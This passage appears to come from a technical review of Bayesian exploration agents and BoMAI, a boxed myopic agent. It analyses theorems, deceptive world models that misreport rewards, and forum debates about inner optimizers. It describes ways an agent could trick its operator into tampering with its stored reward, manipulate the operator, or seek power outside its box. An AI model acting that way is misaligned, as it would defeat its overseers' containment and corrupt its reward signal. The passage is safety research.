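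ρ = the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × V

where V is the gain that the agent expected from the expedition when it started, and η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action that maximises expected reward under its mixture.

The cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)) ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. At most m expeditions of length m are in progress at once, so their combined probability is at most 1/(m(m + 1)). Summed over all m, these bounds give 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

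Unlike BayesExp, Inq never commits to a whole expedition, so to complete one of m steps it must choose to continue on m separate occasions. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would drop sharply infinitely often. The inefficiency is large for long expeditions. The probability of completing a given six-step expedition by following that expedition alone is at most (1/252)^6, about 1 in 256 trillion. The real chance may be far higher, because other expeditions often recommend the same actions.

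BoMAI and Mentee, two agents designed with safety in mind, use similar rules to decide when a mentor should act in the agent's place.

### Why its predictions become accurate

The theorem assumes that the true environment μ is in the class, that every model has positive prior weight, and that the prior has finite entropy. To guarantee finite entropy for the class of all computable environments, Cohen and colleagues make each extra bit of program length reduce a model's weight by slightly more than half. The agent's horizon must also be bounded, so that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted, and a constant discount factor ensures this.

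The first part of the proof shows that exploration fades. Consider a new expedition of length m, with expected gain V and probability ρ at each step. Inq completes it with probability at least ρ^m, so on average it really gains at least ρ^m × V. Since ρ is at most ηV, the quantity ρ^(m+1) is at most η times that gain. The gains can't add up to more than the prior's entropy, Ent(w), which leads to

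expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all steps ≤ m × η × Ent(w) / w(μ)

The factor m appears because expeditions that start at successive steps overlap, so the proof sorts them into m sequences without overlap. The factor 1/w(μ) appears because the agent computes expected gains with its own mixture, in which the true environment has weight w(μ). Since the sum is finite, ρ tends to zero with probability 1 for every length. The total probability of exploring then tends to zero too, because expeditions of length M or more have a combined probability of at most 1/M and there are only finitely many shorter lengths.

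The second part turns this into accurate predictions. For any m-step course of action and any sequence of outcomes, Cohen and colleagues show that

(true probability − mixture's probability)² ≤ V / w(μ | h)

where V is now the largest expected gain of any m-step expedition. The true model's posterior weight w(μ | h) never falls to zero in the limit, for the same reason as in the proof for Thompson sampling. As V tends to zero, the error does too. This holds for every course of action, including those the agent hardly ever takes, so Inq also learns the truth about bad actions, which optimistic agents may leave untested.

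With a bounded horizon, nearly all of a policy's value comes from the next m steps, for some fixed m. Inq eventually predicts those steps accurately under every policy, so the policy it considers best is nearly the best. It also rarely interrupts that policy to explore. With probability 1, Inq's value therefore approaches the best still attainable.

This argument doesn't establish a rate of convergence, and the theorem doesn't account for opportunities that the agent destroys along the way. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the result fails for unbounded horizons, because the agent's horizon could grow faster than its ability to predict that far ahead. More tentatively, they suspect that no agent can succeed in that case. Inq is computable with a finite model class but not with the class of all computable environments, for which no strongly asymptotically optimal agent is computable.

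### How a dominant deceptive model delays the test

The theorem implies that, even with a dogmatic prior, a deceptive model can't mislead Inq forever about anything that matters within its horizon. Suppose that only the hell model and the true one remain, at odds of 100 to 1, and that the first reward after a departure would show which is right. Departing then has an expected information gain of about 0.056 nats. With η = 1, one-step expeditions alone would make Inq depart after 18 steps on average, whereas AIXI never does.

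This method is weak because the agent computes the expected information gain with its own posterior. If it is nearly certain of the deceptive model, it expects a test to confirm that model, so the expected gain is close to zero. In World 1, trying B once has an expected gain of 0.00175 nats, although the outcome will probably surprise the agent. With η = 1, an agent that considered only one-step expeditions would first try B after about 570 steps on average.

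This delay reflects the factor 1/w(μ) in the proof. The true model contributes its weight times KL(μ ‖ ξ) to the expected gain. For B the divergence is about 1.75, but the weight of 1/1,001 reduces the contribution to about 0.00175 nats. A small expected gain is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when w(μ) is small. For an expected gain of 0.00175 nats, the proof bounds the squared error at about 1.75, which rules nothing out because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only if the gain falls below 0.00001 nats.

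Inq as Cohen and colleagues define it tries B much sooner than the figure of 570 steps suggests, because it also considers longer expeditions. The table gives the approximate average number of steps before the first trial of B, with η = 1.

| Expeditions considered | Odds of 1,000 to 1 | Odds of 1,000,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step only | 570 | 570,000 |
| Up to six steps | 11 | 6,300 |
| Every length | 7 | 50 |

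At odds of 1,000 to 1, an expedition of five or more steps has an expected gain above its cap, so the cap sets its probability and the deceptive model's large weight doesn't affect it. With a more lopsided prior, the caps apply only to longer expeditions, but some expeditions are always long enough. A practical agent that considers only short expeditions loses this protection, and its delay eventually grows in proportion to the odds.

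These figures assume that an expedition still prescribes B after the agent has departed from it by taking A. The definition doesn't specify whether it does. If only new expeditions count, the last row becomes about 26 and 1,200 steps.

After the first reward from B, the agent becomes less certain and explores more. If B gives a reward on each of its first four trials, the full version of Inq displaces the deceptive model in roughly 15 steps, while a Thompson sampling agent takes about 1,130.

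Inq also returns to B in World 2, where B is the worse action. By a rough calculation, it tries B about 30 times in the first million steps, compared with a dozen for Thompson sampling. With a 10% chance of irreversible harm per trial, the chance that Inq causes such harm at least once is about 95%.

Other measures of what there is to learn depend less on the posterior. The 2014 version of BayesExp uses the largest disagreement between any surviving model and the mixture instead of a weighted average, so a low weight on the true model doesn't by itself make its disagreement count for less. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) analyses a bandit rule whose probability of exploring depends only on time. When the rule explores, it selects the action whose reward estimate is most uncertain. Otherwise, it selects the action with the highest predicted reward. The exploration probability at step t is t^(2α − 1), with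 α between 1/4 and 1/2. For α = 0.4, this gives about 79,000 exploratory choices in the first million steps.

The rule measures uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. In a standard Gaussian process with fixed settings, that margin depends on which actions the agent has tried, and a low predicted reward doesn't reduce it. Under-reporting an action's reward therefore can't postpone the test of that action, unless the settings wrongly imply that trying A reveals a lot about B.

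### Learning things that don't matter

Information gain gives facts that don't affect reward the same weight as facts that do. Suppose World 1 has a third action, D, which gives no reward but displays the next digit of a fixed string of 1,000 random binary digits. Each new digit provides 0.69 nats of information, about 400 times the expected gain from trying B. With η = 1, Inq would read digits for nearly all of its first 1,000 steps and rarely try B, because it directs each expedition to where the total gain is highest.

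The prior's finite entropy ensures that such distractions eventually end, but it doesn't ensure that they end soon. In an environment full of harmless facts, a deceptive model could go undetected for a long time, even if a single trial would expose it.

*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure that takes the structure of the rewards into account and gives a necessary and sufficient exploration criterion for asymptotic optimality. This measure is better than information gain for refuting reward misreports, because the digits D displays don't affect which policy is best. Information gain is preferable only if accuracy about bad actions also matters, as it does in MERL's tests.

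### The grid-world experiment

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulations using AIXIjs. The agent moves on a square grid, where one cell contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent enters. They used 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids and averaged the results over 50 runs. They set the discount factor to 0.99 and η to 1, after finding that values of η up to 1 worked well.

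The agents planned by sampling 600 possible futures, each six steps long, so Inq considered no expedition longer than six steps. Its prior was uniform over the models.

On the smaller grid, all three agents performed about equally well. On the larger one, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly and did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the Thompson agent often draws a model in which the dispenser is more than six steps away. It then finds no reward within its planning horizon and moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have an incentive to visit cells they haven't seen, which is enough for good exploration in a grid-world.

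The experiment shows that an approximate Inq can run and that it searches a large space well. It provides little evidence about deceptive models, because it included none. With a uniform prior, no false model starts with an advantage, so the factor 1/w(μ) is no larger than the number of models. A more relevant test would give nearly all the prior weight to a model that predicts no reward from the dispenser's cell, and measure how the time until the agent first enters that cell grows with the prior odds favoring that model.

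## BoMAI: exploration by a human mentor

Inq chooses which actions to test, including ruinous ones. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which Cohen and colleagues published in 2020, leaves exploration to a human mentor. Its designers wanted a general-purpose agent that learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor and has no reason to seek power in the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps this design and fills in parts the first version left open.

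### Episodes in a sealed room

BoMAI acts in episodes, each with the same number of steps. At every step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator sits with the computer in a sealed room. A button opens the door, but pressing it ends the episode first, and BoMAI then gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

"Myopic" means that BoMAI plans only for the rewards of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, BoMAI has received all of that episode's rewards. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it. AIXI, by contrast, could use such power to control its own reward signal and give itself the maximum reward forever.

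The isolation has to be physical. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build this. One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* would still not trust the box with a superintelligent agent, which might find a channel to the outside that nobody knows about.

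At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its MAP model and works out which policy would earn the most reward in that episode if the model were true. It then either follows that policy for the whole episode or has the mentor, who is a different person from the operator, choose every action instead. When the mentor acts, BoMAI observes the actions and their results, and updates its beliefs about both the world and the mentor.

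### Why a person does the exploring

In the forum discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why BoMAI doesn't explore automatically. Cohen answered that the information-seeking methods he had considered were unsafe because of their "insatiable curiosity". An agent that uses one "has to try killing everyone just to check" whether this secretly brings reward. The class of all computable environments includes some in which a catastrophe brings the maximum reward from then on, and ordinary experience gives no evidence against them.

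An agent that explores for information keeps testing new policies however much reward it already gets. Another commenter thought that self-directed exploration would be harmless if the agent had an easy way to get full reward, such as manipulating the operator, because it would never try anything harder. That is reasonable to expect of an agent that acts only for reward, but not of one that also explores for information.

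A human mentor already has good reasons to believe that killing everyone doesn't lead to high reward, so they never need to test it. But this limits BoMAI to learning from what the mentor is willing to try.

### When BoMAI calls the mentor

BoMAI hands over an episode with probability

p = the smaller of 1 and η × IG

where IG is the expected information gain from an episode led by the mentor, and η is a constant. To calculate IG, BoMAI has to predict what the mentor would do. It therefore keeps a second set of models, each a possible policy for the mentor, with prior weights of their own. IG measures how far BoMAI expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor together to move.

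World 1 of the two-armed example shows the effect of including the mentor. Suppose each episode lasts one step, η is 1, and the mentor always takes B, which BoMAI assigns probability 1. The first mentor-led episode then comes after about 570 episodes on average, the same wait as for Inq when it is limited to one-step expeditions. If B yields a reward four times in a row, BoMAI drops the deceptive model after about 650 episodes.

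Now suppose BoMAI considers two mentors equally likely, one who always takes A and one who always takes B. A single episode would show which is the real one, which adds 0.69 nats to the expected gain. BoMAI therefore calls the mentor almost immediately, and the mentor's first choice of B also tests the deceptive model. The same four rewards now take about 78 episodes in total. Uncertainty about the mentor can make BoMAI test the deceptive model sooner, but only while that uncertainty lasts.

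### What the mentor guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove four results about BoMAI's performance. They assume that BoMAI's class of world models contains the true environment μ, that its class of policies contains the mentor's true policy πʰ, and that the prior has finite entropy.

**Exploration fades.** BoMAI's exploration probabilities satisfy

expected sum of p² over all episodes ≤ η × Ent(w) / (w(πʰ) × w(μ))

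The information BoMAI expects to gain in an episode is at least p × IG, where p is the probability that it calls the mentor and IG is the gain from doing so. Since p is at most η × IG, p × IG is at least p²/η. As in the proof for Inq, the prior's entropy, Ent(w), limits the total gain, so the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. The bound on this sum has the prior weights of the truth in its denominator.

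The mentor may keep leading episodes forever even though the sum of squares is finite. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.6, but the mentor would lead about 14 of the first million episodes and still lead more after that. The expected number of mentor-led episodes among the first N is at most the square root of the product of N and the bound. In World 1 with two possible mentors, the bound is about 1,400, which allows some 37,000 mentor-led episodes in the first million, although about five would usually be enough. For a real person in the real world, both prior weights would be tiny. If each were 2^(−100), the bound would be around 10^60.

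**Predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate.** With probability 1, the MAP model's predictions for an episode led by the mentor approach the true probabilities. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues suppose that the MAP model misjudges the probability of some possible episode by at least ε. If that episode happened, the weight of either the MAP model or the true model would have to move noticeably. BoMAI also can't consider the episode negligible, because at least one of these models gives it a probability of at least ε, and the MAP model has at least as much weight as the true one. The expected information gain is therefore at least

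½ × z³ × ε × (1 − √(1 − ε))²

where z is the lowest weight that the true combination of world and mentor ever has. With probability 1, z is above zero. An error that kept returning would keep pushing the exploration probability back above a fixed level, but that probability tends to zero, so the error must too.

The guaranteed minimum can be very small. In World 1, with two possible mentors and an error of 0.8, it is at most about 1.5 × 10^(−11) nats. A low exploration probability is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, as with Inq. Cohen and colleagues also note that the agent can't work out how its expected gain limits its error.

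**Predictions about BoMAI's own policy become accurate.** Hutter had proved that a MAP model's predictions of a sequence converge to the truth if the true model has positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues apply this theorem to BoMAI's whole history, including the mentor's episodes. Once the chance of calling the mentor is below one half, the combined prediction's error is at least half of any error about BoMAI's own policy. The combined prediction's error goes to zero, so the error about BoMAI's own policy must too, though a MAP agent can make an enormous number of errors first.

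**BoMAI eventually earns at least as much as the mentor.** BoMAI chooses the policy that its MAP model rates highest, so the model rates this policy at least as high as the mentor's. Both ratings become accurate, so for any fixed amount, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that amount in only finitely many episodes. The mentor's expected reward here is what the mentor would earn from the same point in the history.

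Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than a person because it would draw every possible inference from what it observes. They give the example of medical research, where BoMAI could propose treatments the mentor would never have thought of if it had enough relevant data. None of the theorems proves this. They also suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, which gives up any guarantee of further improvement.

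### Accuracy for two policies only

The theorems guarantee accurate predictions only about what the mentor would do and what BoMAI itself does. If the mentor in World 1 always takes A, nobody ever tests B, although Inq would have. BoMAI gets a reward of 0.5 per step forever, the same as the mentor, and the theorem about reward holds even though B would give 0.9.

The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task to help. Suppose the mentor takes B one time in ten and earns 0.54 on average. The deceptive model is wrong about the episodes where the mentor takes B, so BoMAI eventually drops it, takes B every time and earns 0.9. But this takes much longer than with a mentor who always takes B. If BoMAI already knows how often the mentor takes B, the expected gain is a tenth as large, so it calls the mentor a tenth as often, and only one call in ten tests B. The average wait for the first test is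 therefore a hundred times longer, about 57,000 episodes instead of 570.

In World 2 a sensible mentor always takes A, but BoMAI still tries B because its MAP model at first predicts too much reward from it. In the episodes BoMAI leads, it tries B as often as the greedy agent does and runs the same 40% risk of irreversible harm. The mentor removes the danger of exploring for information, but BoMAI can still cause harm by acting on a false prediction of reward. To guard against the largest dangers, those outside the room, BoMAI relies on the box and on a prior meant to rule out the relevant false predictions.

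### A false model that only tampering would expose

The box makes it pointless for BoMAI to interfere with the outside world, but BoMAI also has to believe this. Cohen and colleagues describe two models that differ on whether interference is pointless. The first treats the reward as the number the operator enters, and the second treats it as the number stored in the computer's memory. These numbers are the same unless somebody tampers with the memory. Until then, both models predict every observation and reward equally well, so the odds between them don't change.

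The models disagree about a plan in which BoMAI tricks the operator into starting a process after leaving the room, and that process changes the stored number. The plan gains nothing if the reward is what the operator entered, but the memory-based model may predict the maximum reward. An agent usually tests an over-reporting model like this one by acting on it, but here that would mean trying to take over the computer from outside. Nobody wants BoMAI to do that, and the mentor has no reason to do it either.

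### A prior that penalises memory

Cohen and colleagues therefore try to give such models too little weight to become the MAP model. Each world model in BoMAI's class is a program that can use only ℓ memory cells during an episode. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't output observations or rewards. The model's prior weight includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell reduces the weight, and a smaller β reduces it more.

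Nothing outside the room can affect it during an episode, so the true model can treat the outside world as frozen, track only the room, and compute everything else after the episode ends. The memory-based model has to predict how outside events will change the stored reward before it can output that reward, so it should need more cells during the episode. If it needs ten more cells than the true model, the penalty divides its weight by 1,024 for β = 1/2 and by 10^20 for β = 1/100.

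Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside effects of the agent's actions in the same episode. The memory-based model fails this condition. The argument depends on their Space Requirements Assumption, which is that, for small enough ε and with probability 1, every model that is not benign uses more episode memory than the true model if its predictions for the agent's actual behaviour are within ε of the truth. The predictions must be this close over the entire future, not just the next episode.

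Given this assumption, they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

as β → 0, the probability that the MAP model is benign in every episode after some episode i₀ tends to 1

The proof treats all models that use more memory than the true one as a single mixture. If the true model starts with c times the weight of this mixture, the probability that the MAP model comes from the mixture infinitely often is less than 1/c, and a small enough β makes c as large as desired. So with probability close to 1, the MAP model eventually uses no more memory than the true model. It also becomes accurate on-policy, and by the assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory is benign.

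For a fixed β, the theorem leaves some chance that the MAP model never settles on benign models, and it does not bound i₀. The proof also requires a very severe penalty. Suppose a model's prior weight is β^ℓ times a weight for its program, and the true program's weight is 2^(−100). To bring the chance of failure below about one in a thousand, the proof requires β to be around 2^(−110). Each memory cell then lowers the prior weight by a larger factor than the whole description of the true program does. If the true model uses 1,000 cells, which is surely far too few for a room with a person in it, its prior weight is below 10^(−33,000). The bound on exploration has this weight in its denominator, so a penalty chosen for safety makes the guarantee about the mentor's workload practically meaningless.

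Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about what happens before i₀. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could demonstrate the effect of opening the door repeatedly, which might well lead BoMAI to a benign model early on. But these demonstrations can't change the odds between the true model and the memory-based one, because both make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

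Even a benign model does not protect the operator. Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI would still have an incentive to manipulate the operator into giving it full reward, and that the operator might then leave the room with a harmful but very persuasive idea. Cohen thought this was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, since BoMAI's planning would not favour such side effects. He later put "unambitious" in the paper's title because that was the property he had formally shown.

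### Evidence from game-playing agents

To see whether larger environments require more memory, Cohen and colleagues looked at the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning agents. For each of ten tasks, they selected the agent with the smallest network among the neural network agents that scored above the median. They measured the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state, and memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer.

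Width generally rose with size. Balancing a pendulum, with three numbers, needed a width of 8, and balancing a pole on a cart, with four, needed 24. Two tasks in which a robot walks on two legs, with 24 numbers each, needed widths of 400 and 1,600.

This is weak support for the assumption. The two walking tasks have equally large states but differ fourfold in network width, so difficulty matters as well as size. Several of the agents also learn what to do without predicting their environment, so their networks aren't world models. The assumption is specifically that modelling a room and its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data on this, and they present the exercise mainly to show that the assumption is testable.

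### From the 2019 draft to the 2021 version

The draft Cohen posted in 2019 penalised computation time instead of memory. Memory-based models were supposed either to start with less weight or to run out of computing time. The draft also had an "amnesia antechamber" next to the room, and it relied on two assumptions about the prior that the published version doesn't need.

Christiano found a serious problem with the time penalty. The prior penalized the time a model took to make predictions, but not the time needed to construct the model. A program a few bits longer could calculate its predictions for a vast number of episodes, for every possible sequence of actions, and store them in a table. By his estimate, the penalty would have no effect until an episode so late that no real agent could reach it. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that goal-directed reasoners dominated this prior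 at about one in five, which he considered very high for practical purposes. He first revised the time-based prior and then, in the version published in 2020, replaced it with the penalty on memory.

The 2021 journal version specifies the rest of the prior. The 2020 version counted only memory cells and left open how a model's weight should depend on its program. A program can also store information in its internal states, and doubling their number is equivalent to adding one cell. The journal version therefore adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of states to the memory count, which makes it harder to avoid the penalty by moving memory into the states. It also proves that the resulting prior has finite entropy, as the theorems about exploration require. In a smaller correction, the claim that the exploration probability shrinks faster than 1/√i in episode i now applies to the probability's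 expected value.

BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct, so the journal version also proposes two variants. In the first, two agents in the same sealed room argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The second, "enlightening" BoMAI, gets no reward from the operator. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states how likely it is, and BoMAI's objective is to make that forecast as accurate as possible. BoMAI learns from a log how earlier events turned out, but it predicts the log's contents as though its actions could not affect them, so it does not expect to be able to rig the results. Cohen and colleagues warn that this variant would still need the box, because without the box it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator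 with a better forecaster.

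## A model that is honest only where it is tested: an objection to BoMAI

BoMAI's theorems guarantee accurate predictions about two policies, the mentor's and BoMAI's own. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described a world model that is accurate about both but can still lead BoMAI to take almost any action that yields enough reward.

The model predicts the true reward for every action the mentor might take and for one other action, the advertised action. Its predictions for all remaining actions can be arbitrary, such as zero, as long as the advertised action still looks best. BoMAI plans with its MAP model, so if this model has the largest posterior weight, BoMAI takes the advertised action. The only constraint is that the advertised action's true reward must be at least as high as that of the mentor's best action, because otherwise BoMAI would do what the mentor does.

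### Six actions

Suppose episodes last one step and BoMAI can take A or B from World 1, or one of four new actions. The mentor takes A four times in five and C the rest. The model predicts a high reward for E.

| Action | Who takes it | True chance of a reward | Chance the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mentor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | nobody | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | mentor | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | nobody | 0.7 | 0 |
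| E | BoMAI | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| F | nobody | 0.2 | 0 |

BoMAI takes E because 0.6 is the highest number in the last column. A model that reported 0.7 for D and 0 for E would make it take D instead, and one that reported B truthfully would make it take B. No model can get BoMAI to take F for long. If a model truthfully reported 0.2 for F, BoMAI would prefer A, and a model that falsely reported 0.8 would lose likelihood, on average, each time BoMAI acted on that report.

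The mentor's episodes test A and C, and BoMAI's own episodes test E. The model in the table predicts all three correctly, so experience never changes the odds between it and the true model. The guarantee about reward also holds, since the mentor earns 0.46 on average and BoMAI earns 0.6. BoMAI could be earning 0.9, but its history contains no evidence of this.

Calling the mentor more often wouldn't help, and BoMAI has no reason to do so, because it can't learn from A or C which of the two models is right. Inq would find out by trying B. If the odds favour the false model by 1,000 to 1, η = 1, and Inq considers only one-step expeditions, it first tries B after about 145 steps on average. The first reward from B then eliminates the false model, which gave that outcome a probability of zero.

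So the misreports that can survive mentor exploration and still affect what BoMAI does are under-reports of actions that neither the mentor nor BoMAI takes.

A more adventurous mentor would leave fewer actions untested, but the actions it rarely took would still go untested for a very long time. If the mentor takes B once in 1,000 episodes and BoMAI already knows this, BoMAI also calls the mentor a thousandth as often, so the average wait for the first test is about 145 million episodes. BoMAI's real actions are pieces of text, and any mentor will type only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

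The problem also grows as BoMAI becomes more capable. Cohen and colleagues hope that BoMAI will propose research no human mentor would have thought of. If a thousand such proposals would all impress the operator more than the mentor's best proposal, a model of this kind could determine which of them the operator sees.

How much this matters depends on whether anything in the model has aims. If nothing does, the misreports in the table only reduce BoMAI's expected reward by 0.3 per episode. The commenter was worried about "malicious inner optimizers", which are goal-directed programs that arise inside a world model and use its predictions for their own ends. Such programs might also arise when a developer trains a policy directly. Christiano would have bet at even odds, but not at two to one, that training predictive models instead doesn't make the problem much easier. Cohen guessed that the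 two approaches were about equally vulnerable to it.

### Why everything depends on the prior

The odds between this model and the true model never change, so the false model can't overtake the true one if it starts with less weight. If the true model ranked first in even one episode that BoMAI led, BoMAI would take B, and a reward would eliminate the false model. A steering model therefore needs more prior weight than the true model from the beginning.

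Steering models also interfere with each other. If a model predicts a high reward for D and zero for E, the first reward BoMAI gets from E eliminates it. To avoid elimination while BoMAI follows another model, it would also have to make accurate predictions about the choices BoMAI makes then, which the commenter's description doesn't require.

The 2019 dispute was therefore about whether the prior would rank such a model above the true one. The draft penalised models for computing time and assumed that a model has to waste computation if its predicted rewards depend on what BoMAI's actions do outside the room.

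Cohen replied that the commenter had described a family of models, one for each way of choosing the advertised action. If a model chooses the action based on its effects outside the room, the model's rewards depend on those effects, and the assumption rules it out. If it chooses in some other way, it is benign, because it isn't using BoMAI to change anything outside.

The commenter had already suggested that the steering model might use less computation overall. The true model has to work out what every action would lead to, while the steering model can return zero immediately for any action it dismisses. Cohen answered that computation counts only for the actions BoMAI takes. For those actions the steering model saves no computation, since it must predict the result of E as accurately as the true model does and also needs computation to choose E.

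The commenter at first doubted that the assumption covered this model, because the model's false zeros aren't caused by anything outside the room. In an edit, the commenter withdrew the doubt and accepted that the harmful versions belong to the class Cohen's assumption was meant to exclude. I think that is right on the draft's terms, but the draft's prior was later dropped.

### The same arguments under a penalty on memory

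The published prior penalises only the memory a model uses during an episode, which weakens Cohen's reply. Between episodes, when memory use is not penalised, a steering model can forecast the outside effects of every action and then carry only its choice, a single letter in the table, into the next episode.

For real text, the choice takes more cells. An answer of 100 characters needs about 800, and in a longer episode the plan must allow for each reply the operator might type. With two possible replies per step, a ten-step plan contains 1,023 answers. A short rule might be enough, such as a phrase that every favoured answer must contain. But if each cell divides a model's weight by 100 (β = 1/100), even 20 extra cells divide the weight by 10^40.

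The commenter's point about savings, however, becomes stronger. The memory limit is a single number for the whole program, so the true model needs enough cells for the most demanding action BoMAI could take, even if nobody ever takes it. Suppose it needs 1,000 cells to predict the response to some intricate text, but only 980 for everything that BoMAI and the mentor actually do. The class also contains the same program with a limit of 980 cells, which predicts equally well in practice and, with β = 1/100, has 10^40 times the prior weight of the true model. On the intricate text, this version runs out of memory and outputs something unreliable. BoMAI tries the text and discovers the error if the predicted reward is high, but never tries it if the predicted reward is low.

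A strong memory penalty can therefore favour under-reports that nobody designed. These reduce the agent's reward but serve no aim, and they may even prevent deliberate steering, because a model that steers needs extra code and extra memory cells to make its choice. To make up for both, it would have to predict the room with less memory than competing models.

Christiano and Wei Dai suggested in 2019, without proof, that goal-directed reasoners inside a simple program could work out the laws of physics and then derive efficient approximations that would take far longer to write down directly. The published prior does not penalize the memory the reasoners use for this between episodes. Cohen replied, also without proof, that misleading BoMAI later would take extra code, the same objection that Xu rejects.

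David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, raised the related difficulty that predicting the operator's replies may already involve simulating events outside the room, because the operator thinks about what will happen after leaving it. Cohen accepted that a model could reuse some of that work, but he doubted that the operator would imagine everything an accurate model of later episodes has to include. Under the memory penalty, a model can put off modelling later episodes until the current one is over. A steering rule that relied only on what the operator imagines might then need very few extra memory cells.

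The definition of a benign model is also a problem. If a program draws up its list of favoured answers before the episode starts, nothing BoMAI does during the episode can affect the list. The model predicts the operator's reward for answers on the list and zero for all others. Read literally, the definition counts this model as benign, so the safety theorem allows BoMAI to use it forever. Cohen's 2019 reply works only if the definition is read more broadly, so that a forecast of outside effects counts as depending on them. The theorem then excludes the model only if the Space Requirements Assumption holds for it, and savings like the one above could make that assumption false.

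The commenter suggested that the disagreement arose because Cohen was concerned with models that give BoMAI bad incentives. In this objection, BoMAI seeks only reward within the episode, and the goals that cause trouble are inside the model.

### Christiano's argument that failures must run out

Christiano didn't see why the safety theorem needed a special prior. To act on the memory-based model, which treats the reward as the number stored in the computer, BoMAI has to carry out a plan for which that model and the true model predict different results. The actual result then makes the false model less likely, at least on average. The true model never loses all its weight, so such clear disagreements can happen only finitely many times. After the last of them, BoMAI no longer acts on the incentive to tamper, even if the memory-based model still ranks first. If the two models disagree about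 something the mentor does, the mentor's episodes eventually test that disagreement too.

Cohen accepted the logic but objected that it gets safety by "trial and error, applied to unsafe policies". BoMAI would try to interfere with its computer, fail, and learn from the failure. He had wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour along the way, one showing that predictions about untested actions become harmless even if no one tests those actions.

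Cohen's objection is serious because the argument works only if the attempts to change the stored reward fail. If BoMAI succeeded in changing it to 1, it would receive the reward that the memory-based model predicted, and the model that was supposed to win would lose weight. Christiano explicitly assumed that every round runs as intended, with no memory corruption. Cohen and colleagues likewise assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

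The argument doesn't apply to the steering model in the table. When BoMAI takes E, the steering model and the true model predict the same thing, so BoMAI can take E forever without the steering model making a wrong prediction. The commenter made a similar point against Cohen's summary of his proof, arguing that the model's predictions about untested actions can be arbitrarily bad and that it might plausibly remain the MAP model forever.

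Christiano had another doubt about the special prior. He thought many things besides the computer's memory could cause the same kind of trouble, and that the theorem dealt with them only in the limit. Cohen had hoped to avoid relying on the limit.

### How long the unsafe period lasts

Wei Dai asked whether anyone could put a concrete bound on the time before BoMAI becomes benign, and whether that time might be impractically long. He wrote that a user needs either a guarantee that every episode is benign or a limit on the total loss. Cohen pointed to an appendix but said he hadn't thought it through carefully. He also agreed that the draft didn't mention the assumption that nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime.

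One precaution is to have the mentor lead a fixed number of episodes at the start, but Cohen explained that this covers only part of the period before the guarantee takes effect. In the draft, the guarantee takes effect once BoMAI has rejected the simple memory-based models and its predictions about its own policy have become accurate. The mentor can stay in charge until BoMAI has rejected those models. But BoMAI learns about its own policy mainly by following it, so a longer opening also delays accurate predictions about that policy. With a long enough opening, BoMAI's first episode in control would be benign, but a period would follow in which it might not be.

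Cohen thought this period was less dangerous than it sounds, because by then a model could be harmful only if it was also wrong about the results of BoMAI's own actions. BoMAI would have to be "confused to be dangerous", as a self-driving car would. He couldn't think of a model that was both dangerous and likely to rank first at that stage, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the memory-based model.

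He also sketched an argument, which he labelled "shady", that the guarantee might in effect arrive much sooner. Suppose BoMAI considers only models that run within some computing budget. If we treat the best predictions possible on that budget as the true probabilities, the same theorems apply, and BoMAI should become accurate much earlier. But real outcomes don't follow those approximate probabilities. The proofs require the true model to be in the class, and it no longer would be.

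One of the published paper's informal arguments about the early period is that eventual safety "doesn't happen by accident", which suggests that everything pushes BoMAI towards safety throughout its life. Wei Dai had objected to this passage in the draft because it would be misleading if goal-directed reasoners could control BoMAI early on. Cohen agreed that it would then be misleading, but he didn't expect such reasoners to be able to control BoMAI. He suspects that BoMAI is unambitious for its entire lifetime, although he has shown this only in the limit. The result in the 2021 journal version is still only that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious, and nobody seems to have published a bound since.

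Christiano's argument doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe either, because it limits the number of failures but not their timing. A program needs very little code to delay its first false prediction until, say, episode 10^100. To establish when BoMAI becomes safe, a theorem would need a further assumption about which false models outrank the true one and how soon each makes a mistake that BoMAI can observe.

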